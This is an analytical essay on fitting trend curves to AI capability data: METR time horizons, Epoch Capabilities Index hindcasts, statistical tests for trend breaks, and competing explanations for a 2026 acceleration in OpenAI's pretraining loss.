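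horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The model uses one sigmoid in release date for the base part and another for reasoning, so the trend has six free parameters. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base part and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. If this model is right, growth will end unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives.

To support the idea, they prove a theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, more slowly after each one, and hardly at all after the last. On a logarithmic chart, each sigmoid adds a fixed amount of slope before its inflection point and almost none afterwards, so the total slope can only fall. But METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2023, which means the slope has risen. The fitted model can speed up only because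 it adds 1 to the reasoning term, and the theorem leaves out that 1. The theorem explains how technologies that each level off can combine into long exponential growth, but not the recent acceleration.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.37 for their sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. The square roots give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR fitted its line to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimize errors in minutes and scored both curves in minutes.

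The scale used for fitting determines how much each model affects the curve. In minutes, a 20% miss for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, is an error of 35 minutes, and its square is about 1,200. A 20% miss for the first GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, has a square of about 1.2. A least-squares fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

The published numbers are enough to roughly reconstruct the sigmoid and estimate the horizons it implies for older models. METR's old data put Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 56 minutes in February 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes in November. A sigmoid that passes near both, with its midpoint in June, has to double every 70 to 80 days before it begins to flatten. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about ten seconds, while METR's estimate is over five minutes. It gives GPT-2 less than a thousandth of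 a second, while METR's estimate is a few seconds. Measured in minutes, these misses barely affect the fit. The GPT-4 miss adds about 2 to the mean squared error, and the GPT-2 miss adds practically zero. Measured in logarithms, they would be enormous, and the sigmoid would fit far worse than METR's line.

METR's January 2026 update lists old-task horizons for eight of the 15 models. With horizons measured in minutes, an exponential fitted to those eight has a mean squared error of about 100, and a sigmoid about 50. The sigmoid, which has an extra parameter, therefore has about a twofold advantage, much smaller than the twelvefold one in the paper.

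Another comparison in the paper shows how much the fitting method matters. Ge and colleagues also fitted their two-part model with exponentials in place of sigmoids. Setting the reasoning term to zero in that version gives METR's exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well, but its error was 2,874.67, more than eight times METR's.

Logarithms suit these data better because METR's uncertainty is roughly a constant factor at every task length. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes and called the result on trend. A curve that fits such measurements to within 5 minutes follows them much more closely than their accuracy justifies.

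### Four shapes with nearly the same score

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoided the problem of scale by fitting every curve in the same way. Moss gave each AI an ability score and each task a difficulty score, which rises with the logarithm of the time humans need but varies between tasks of the same length. Moss then tried four shapes for how ability changes with release date. A straight line on this scale means the time horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic means it grows superexponentially.

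The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from a timeline model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Shape | Free parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
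| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Moss scored each shape by leaving out one result at a time and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the fitted curve gave to the left-out results. The totals differ by at most about 6 points, which is little for a sum over thousands of results. The score is also a weak test of forecasting, because the fit still includes the same AI's results on other tasks, so the curve is never tested on a date missing from the data.

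Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it. Moss notes that the intervals in the table are too narrow because the fit treats METR's figures for how long tasks take humans as exact.

Kwa replied in the comments that Moss had used only the newer task set, although METR has data going back to GPT-2. Kwa guessed that the best fits over the whole period would be the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards. This is a reasonable guess because a curve that bends sharply enough to fit the fast growth since 2024 tends to be nearly flat a few years earlier, when horizons were already growing steadily.

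When Moss added the older models, the scores moved even closer, to within about 3 points of each other, and none of the four smooth curves fit the visible kink in the data around 2024 well. The older models are therefore a reason to doubt extreme curvature, but Moss's scores did not distinguish between the four shapes.

### A measure that goes to infinity

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares an exponential with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. For METR's 50% horizons, the Akaike weights, which convert AIC scores into shares that add up to 1, were 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. This is a negligible difference of 0.4 AIC points. The analysis leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post warns that the result is sensitive to such choices.

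The same post has a more dramatic result for a measure of its own, the longest task at which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and the hyperbola got an Akaike weight of 0.99. But the definition itself can produce infinity. Suppose the chance of success falls with task length t along a logistic curve with height a and slope β, for AI and for people. The two curves cross where

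log t = (a_AI − a_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

As the AI's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity, even without a dramatic change in the AI's ability on any actual task.

The post forecast that AI would pass METR's human baseline at every task length in September 2026, or by April 2027 if people performed better than METR's data suggest. An addendum reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the newest model in the fit, had already roughly caught up with the human slope. The forecast moved by nine months after one new model, so it is not very stable. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made the slopes too shallow, and such errors have an especially large effect on a measure that divides by a small difference between slopes.

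### The case against expecting a plateau

Growth in AI capability must level off eventually, but Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that this does not tell us when. People often cite it as a reason to expect a plateau soon, and Alexander collects forecasts that made the same mistake. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that birth rates were about to stabilise in countries where they then kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, while installations kept rising. Alexander gives first place among these forecasts to the sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues.

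These examples show that early predictions of a plateau can fail, but Alexander chose them because they failed. Alexander's chart of airspeed records is a counterexample, since the record has stayed at about 3,500 km/h. Measuring how often plateau forecasts were right would require a list of all such forecasts.

For someone who doesn't understand what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

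T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts another seven years is 50%.

The Lindy's law estimate depends on when the trend began. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed, and several analyses found that progress sped up in 2024. For a two-year-old trend, the law gives a 50% chance of another change within two years, in either direction. It is therefore a reasonable argument against confidence in an immediate plateau, but only weak support for any particular growth rate.

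### The ceiling in the sigmoid

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their sigmoid in the text, but the inflection point gives it. At t = t₀ the exponent is zero, and e⁰ is 1, so

h(t₀) = γ / (1 + 1) = γ / 2

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here falls on 6 June. On the old tasks, METR put OpenAI's o3 at 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 at 109 minutes in July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes for 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The fitted curve may not pass exactly through that point, so the ceiling could be 10 or 20 minutes higher or lower.

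METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was 11 hours 59 minutes, 3.5 times the ceiling. The new tasks explain only part of this. They raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and dividing the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 1.55 still leaves 7.7 hours. Barry also recalculated the horizon without the public tasks, with a correction for noise in the human times and with several kinds of curve. The lowest result, 5 hours 9 minutes, is still above the ceiling, as is the lower end of METR's interval, 5 hours.

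Evidence against the sigmoid appeared before the preprint, which is dated 9 February 2026. On 19 December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. That estimate is 40% above the sigmoid's ceiling, though its interval included the ceiling. Ge and colleagues had left the model out of their data.

The two-part model allowed more growth, but it probably failed too. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, when the seven-month trend gives a horizon of roughly four hours. The reasoning part passed its midpoint in June, so that part could at most double from there, and the base part had little growth left. That limits the forecast to about eight hours, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February.

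Fits of this kind are unreliable because a sigmoid looks like an exponential until it nears its midpoint. For dates well before t₀, the formula is approximately

h ≈ γ × e^(k(t − t₀))

Doubling the ceiling γ and moving the midpoint t₀ later by one doubling time leaves the early part of the curve nearly unchanged, so early data can't be used to distinguish a low ceiling reached soon from a high one reached later. METR gives this as its reason for not using a logistic trend, since small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Only points on the flattening part of the curve can determine the ceiling, and Ge and colleagues had three models released after their estimated midpoint.

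### Scoring METR's line on later models

METR's own trend line can also be tested against later models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, and found that horizons doubled every seven months. Extending that trend from Sonnet 3.7 gives a forecast for each later model. For a model released nine months later, the forecast horizon is 2^(9/7), or 2.4, times as long.

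The table compares these forecasts with METR's estimates. It also includes the reconstructed sigmoid and three forecasts that start from Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon and use the growth rates METR published in January 2026. All figures are in hours.

| Curve | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | METR's update (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
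| Seven-month line from March 2025 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Rate since 2019 | – | 6.9 | 19 |
| Rate since 2023 | – | 7.9 | 36 |
| Rate since 2024 | – | 9.4 | 90 |
| METR's estimate | 4.8 (old tasks), 5.3 (new) | 12 | about 40 |

The seven-month line was too low each time, by a factor of 2.4 for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, nearly 5 for Opus 4.6 and 6 by November. Its forecasts for the two Opus models were slightly lower than the sigmoid's, but it did better than the sigmoid in November. After that the line keeps rising, while the sigmoid has levelled off.

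The original study also predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow from 50 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours in about four and a half years, by the second half of 2029. If it started at 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, it would reach a working month in just over seven months, by mid-2027.

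All three January rates gave forecasts inside the wide interval for Opus 4.6. For November, the rate since 2023 gave the closest forecast, and the rate since 2024 gave one that was too high by a factor of two. The November figure is for GPT-6 Astra, which came out before METR's update, so all three forecasts for that model should be somewhat lower than the table shows. Lower forecasts would favour a rate between the two faster ones, although METR's change of tasks could account for a difference of this size.

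An earlier forecast of slower growth has also not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, puts growth at about ten times a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies cannot keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, once it makes up a sizable share of their computing costs. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means growth of ten times a year, but the forecast has another year to run.

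### Forecasts that were too fast, and forecasts that nobody can score

Some curves have been too high. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5, including a 25-minute horizon at an 80% success rate. A reader pointed out that the superexponential curve in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress, showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. In December, METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*), about a ninth of the forecast.

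At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 was ahead of METR's long-run line, but at 80% it was no better than older models. Whether a model counts as evidence of acceleration can therefore depend on the success rate chosen. Another reader in the same thread noted that AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

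Other forecasts gave a date and a number, but METR could not measure horizons precisely enough to score them. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before METR tested an early version of the model. It used a line relating general capability scores to METR horizons for 14 reasoning models (R² = 0.977). *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) used a similar relationship with Anthropic's own capability index and got about 40 hours.

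Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Donahue's forecast matches the headline figure, but that figure is a lower limit, and the interval also includes Todd's estimate. The two forecasts differ by more than one doubling, or several months of growth, and we can't tell from this measurement which was better.

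Before the results came in, Todd also listed what to watch, including the 80% horizon of Mythos and whether the next one or two major models would be above trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naming the tests in advance prevents a forecaster from later choosing whichever measure happened to move.

### Epoch AI's hindcast of eight curves

A hindcast can compare many curves without waiting for new models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of progress:

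- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a single scale
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The table lists the curves from slowest growth to fastest. A straight line on METR's measure already means exponential growth, because the data are logarithms.

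| Curve | Free parameters | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | 2 | Progress at a constant rate |
| Two straight lines | 4 | Separate trends for reasoning models and other models |
| Line with an optional breakpoint | 2 or 4 | One change of slope, if BIC favours it |
| Line with a logarithmic term | 3 | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | 3 | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | 4 | Acceleration with an adjustable exponent |
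| Exponential | 3 | The rate of progress itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | 3 | Progress reaches infinity on a fixed date |

Epoch AI tested the curves on an expanding window of data. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to the models available in January 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were for later ones. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the record. For the other measures, it started between June 2024 and January 2025, so that each curve had at least four or five points at first. Epoch AI decided beforehand to rank the curves by their average error over the following six months.

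Epoch AI also varied which models it counted. One version of the data used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more converted the records into daily values, one of them by interpolating between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. To test whether a ranking of the curves was stable, Epoch AI removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and checked whether a different curve came first.

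The two separate straight lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

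The four-parameter curve's success in predicting later models is stronger evidence of acceleration than a comparison of how well the curves fit the original data, because a curve that followed noise would have predicted those models badly. Some of the acceleration on METR's measure could come from its scale, because the leading models of 2023 and 2024 were crossing the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder as the time humans need increases. But the Epoch Capabilities Index also showed the acceleration, and it doesn't use human completion times.

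The winning curve has a separate line for reasoning models, which no forecaster could have drawn in January 2024 because reasoning models did not exist yet. Epoch AI chose that division after seeing how the models performed. The hindcast therefore tests whether the two lines extrapolate well once the data include some reasoning models, but not whether a forecaster would have known to draw them. Epoch AI also says that the division is imprecise, because companies increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used to answer each question at about the same time.

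Another limitation is that none of the eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch AI wanted to know whether progress had accelerated, and it constrained the smooth curves to bend only upwards. Including a sigmoid would have allowed the hindcast to test the claim by Ge and colleagues directly.

There are fewer independent tests than there appear to be, because each window adds one model to the previous window and so the tests reuse the same few 2025 releases. The measures also overlap. Todd's best guess is that progress in mathematics drives the upper end of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so agreement between that index and the mathematics index partly counts the same evidence twice. All three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much.

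Several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI says it can't give a precise growth rate. The test supports acceleration over a single straight line. But the accelerating curves stay close together over six months, so the test gives little guidance about 2030, when a quadratic and a hyperbola would be far apart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026

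In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and published the first forecast for it. An individual benchmark is useful only for models that neither fail nearly everything nor solve nearly everything, so they estimated a shared ability scale from many overlapping benchmarks. This allows a trend to continue after any one benchmark becomes too easy. A straight line through their results rose by 0.55 units a year, and they extended it for three years, which gave a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. They called this extrapolation naive and noted that the trend might already have changed and that AI could speed up AI research.

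Four months later, Epoch AI found in a hindcast that a single straight line was not the best predictor of the index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 150, so continuing from there at that rate gives about 168 in early November 2026.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 on the index, and Epoch AI's newsletter reported that this beat the earlier trend (*The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026). The gap of about 6 points equals five or six months of progress at the old rate. A week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Two companies reached about the same level within weeks, so a fluke in one model's score is a less likely explanation.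 The two results may have a common cause, since pretraining loss had also begun to fall faster in 2026.

The size of the gap depends on the starting point, GPT-5. If GPT-5 was 3 points below the trend, half of the gap disappears. A line fitted to all the record-setters would be a better baseline than one drawn from a single model, though it would share a problem with METR's line, which is that every point is a record.

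The index is also only as informative as its benchmarks. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

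## Changes of slope identified after the fact

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss was measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that has produced major results in mathematics. The typical probability the models gave to the right next token therefore rose from 37% to 40%, and then to 47%. In the post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies use this measure to set shared safety standards, and acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stands.

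Two days later METR fitted two straight lines to the figures, joined at a breakpoint. The chart in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows the loss falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR chose the breakpoint using the same data it fitted the lines to.

### Four parameters for about a dozen models

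METR's curve has four free parameters: the starting level, the slopes before and after the break, and the date of the break. Cotra and Denain left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit, so about a dozen points remain. Seven models from before 2026 appear by name in published accounts of the chart (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2). Besides the internal model, so do three from 2026 (GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra). Depending on the dates of the unnamed models, the new slope is based on three to five points covering about nine months.

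Some of the earlier points may not be independent. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. If OpenAI built all three on the same base model, which would explain the match, they count as one data point.

The first line also fits its own data poorly. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 the loss fell by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The early data look like a drop followed by a plateau, and the slope of 0.022 averages the two.

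A ratio of two slopes is unstable when the smaller one is close to zero. If the early slope were 0.012 instead of 0.022, the loss would have sped up 13-fold, and if it were 0.032, fivefold. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

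### What a scaling law would have predicted

Standard scaling laws predict that the loss falls more and more slowly. In the formula OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4, the loss L is a floor c plus a term that shrinks as a power of computing power. If computing power grows by a factor g every year, the loss falls at the rate

b × ln g × (L − c)

where b is the size of the exponent. The distance to the floor, L − c, gets smaller as the loss falls, so the rate drops even if computing power keeps growing at the same pace.

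For the rate to rise 7.1-fold, ln g, where g is the factor by which computing power grows each year, has to rise at least 7.1-fold. If computing power had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow at least 3^7.1-fold, or about 2,400-fold, every year. No company can do that, so growth in computing power at the old pace or a somewhat faster one can't explain the break. Either OpenAI's computing power had been growing unusually slowly before 2026, or the company changed its training data or methods, or the measurements are misleading.

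### Fixing the date first or choosing it from the data

Anyone looking for a cause should first check that the break is more than noise. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. The analyst fits the data with a single line and again with a break at a date named beforehand, then compares the two sums of squared errors:

F = (S_line − S_break) / (S_break / (n − 3))

Here n is the number of points, and 3 is the number of free parameters in two joined lines when the date of the change in slope is fixed. With 12 points, random noise around a straight trend produces an F above 5.1 5% of the time.

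That threshold is too low when an analyst picks the date that fits best, because the resulting F is the largest over all the dates the analyst could have picked. Richard Quandt proposed using the largest F in 1960, but analysts had no proper thresholds for it until Donald Andrews published a table in 1993. For one coefficient that may change somewhere in the middle 70% of a long record, Andrews's threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed beforehand.

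Suppose a company releases 12 models at equal intervals, and their losses differ from a fitted straight line by −2, 2, −3, 1, 1, −1, 2, 0, 3, 1, −1 and −3 thousandths. The squares of these differences add up to 44. The table gives the F statistic for a change of slope at each model.

| Break at model | Models after it | F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.6 |
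| 6 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 11 | 1 | 3.7 |

A break at the ninth model cuts the squared error from 44 to 24.5, which gives an F-statistic of 19.5 / (24.5/9), or 7.2. A researcher who had chosen the ninth model in advance could report a significant break, with a p-value of about 0.025, but a researcher who had chosen the sixth could not.

An analyst who searched all the dates needs an F of about 11 for a break to be significant. Random noise around a straight trend gives a largest F of 7.2 or more about one time in eight, so this break is not significant. Both figures come from a geometric method that Harold Hotelling published in 1939 rather than from Andrews's table, which assumes a long record and variables that don't trend. By the same method, an analyst who searches every date but keeps the threshold of 5.1 will find a break in a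 straight trend about one time in five.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does not adequately correct for choosing the date of a bend after seeing the data. It counts the date as one ordinary parameter, so with 12 points it favors a bend that removes 34% of the squared error. When the true trend is straight, noise produces an improvement that large about a quarter of the time.

All these thresholds also assume that each model's error is independent of the previous model's. If setbacks persist from one model to the next, as shocks do in Farmer and Lafond's cost records, apparent breaks are even more common.

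OpenAI's break is much larger than the one in the example. By November 2026 the new slope had lowered the loss about 0.10 more than the old one would have, while the losses of the named models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 differ by at most 0.034. The break would probably pass the stricter test, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The date and shape of the break are less certain. A sudden drop followed by a return to the old slope also has four parameters: a level, a slope, the size of the drop and its date. Fitted dates can also mislead about causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts an earlier acceleration in April 2024 on its own index and in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. The page connects both with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first reasoning model five months after April.

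### Two years of work arriving at once

The most specific explanation comes from gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw adds that OpenAI is widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the computing power it had accumulated for a few larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for a large training run of three to four months.

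gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the long plateau before 2026, and it makes the plateau, not the recent fall, the unusual part of the record. The loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 in a little over three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year. If the 2026 models only caught up, that average is a better guide to the next few years than 0.156. The weakness of gw's account is that it relies on public hints about OpenAI's internal work, and that a few further scale-ups can explain almost any fall that lasts beyond the first model.

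### AI that speeds up its own development

Another possibility is that AI now does enough of the research to speed up progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report from earlier in November that made this case for Anthropic. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

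That estimate also depends on a break in a trend, here in a capability index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with different sets of models, such as public models only or the Opus series only. METR had argued that the data rule out a one-time jump without faster growth. dprkay found that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fits well. On that fit, less of the acceleration could be due to AI research assistance.

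In a comment on METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a different objection by looking at each company's trend separately. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. OpenAI's slope on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's slope changed because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived there a year late. Nobody credited AI research assistance for OpenAI's change in 2024, because AI agents were too weak at the time.

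This is a good reason to doubt that the timing alone shows AI speeding up research. But it can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss, because that is the loss of the base model before any reinforcement learning.

### Code, data and tokens

Some of the change could come from OpenAI measuring the loss on its own code. Companies have been putting more code into their training data, and a model trained on more code predicts code better even if it has not improved at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, scored their models on benchmarks instead of comparing losses because the models had trained on different data. In their small-scale experiments, better data between 2019 and 2025 helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, while better model designs and training methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. A large part of any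 fall in loss may therefore come from data.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tests whether the choice of text matters. It measures the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlate strongly, so measuring on code is probably not the main reason for the shape of OpenAI's curve. However, the open models' training mixes may have changed less than OpenAI's.

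OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises by 11% with no change in the model. A loss of 0.82 would then appear as 0.91. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. A missing correction would hide progress in 2024 and make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it would not produce a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

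### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve, running from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, which serves as a second sample. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it alongside OpenAI's. Anthropic measures loss on different text and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports gw's point that OpenAI's plateau was unusual. Anthropic's apparent acceleration also suggests that some of the acceleration is common to both companies, which gw's account of OpenAI's delayed work does not explain.

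The second curve also allows a fairer test. METR chose February 2026 from OpenAI's data alone, so for Anthropic's data the date was fixed beforehand and the ordinary Chow threshold applies. Finding no break at that date would not rule out one a few months earlier or later, and nostalgebraist's comparison gives a reason to expect companies to change pace at different times.

Faisal adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. If so, better methods and data probably account for more of Anthropic's recent progress than larger training runs do.

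### Why the capability indexes did not bend

If OpenAI's base models improved so much faster in 2026, measures of what the finished models can do should show a matching change of slope. Techkoll reports that Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR found no such change at that time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own capability index. They discuss why in a note of 5 December.

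On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, GPT-4o scored 127 with a loss of about 0.903, and GPT-4.5 scored 137 with a loss of 0.876, a gain of 10 points for a fall of 0.027 in loss. At this rate, the extra fall of 0.10 since February would add roughly 37 points, more than two years of progress at the index's usual pace. One pair of models is a poor basis for such a rate, but even a third of that missing gain should be visible.

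METR suggests that finished models improve in two ways. Their base models get better at predicting the next token, and they get better at using many output tokens, as reasoning models do. For a while OpenAI's models improved mostly in their use of output tokens, and they may now be gaining more from better base models. Both indexes let models use many tokens, so the indexes could rise steadily while the balance between the two kinds of improvement changed.

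Kaplan's figures support the first half of this. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

Ivanov found a similar effect in the 19 open models by predicting each one's index score from its loss and release date, using a formula with three free parameters (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open models. So an index can rise quickly while the loss stays flat, but this does not show that the opposite has happened in 2026.

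METR's explanation for 2026 requires gains from longer reasoning to have slowed just as the loss began to fall faster. METR presents the explanation as a possibility, in a type of note that it reviews less closely than its reports. The explanation relies on a quantity that nobody tracks separately, and such a quantity could reconcile any loss curve with any index. But the explanation does predict that if the same models answered the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output tokens, their scores should show a break in early 2026.

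### Data that would separate the explanations

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI just began to use more compute. If they lie well below it, the company improved its data or methods. People could have made those improvements over two years, as in gw's account, or AI could have sped up the research. Records of when each improvement was first found would help to tell these explanations apart, but OpenAI has not published them.

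The explanations differ on what happens after the backlog runs out, so the next few base models will also help distinguish them. Over six months, the loss falls by 0.078 at the new slope and by 0.011 at the old one. That difference is about twice the width of the whole band from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so one or two new models by mid-2027 should be enough.

| Explanation | What later data should show |
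|---|---|
| Two years of delayed work | The fall slows once OpenAI has caught up |
| AI speeds up research | The fall continues or gets faster, also at fixed computing power and at other companies |
| More code in the training data | The loss falls much less on other kinds of text |
| The change of token method | Loss per character shows steadier progress before 2026 |

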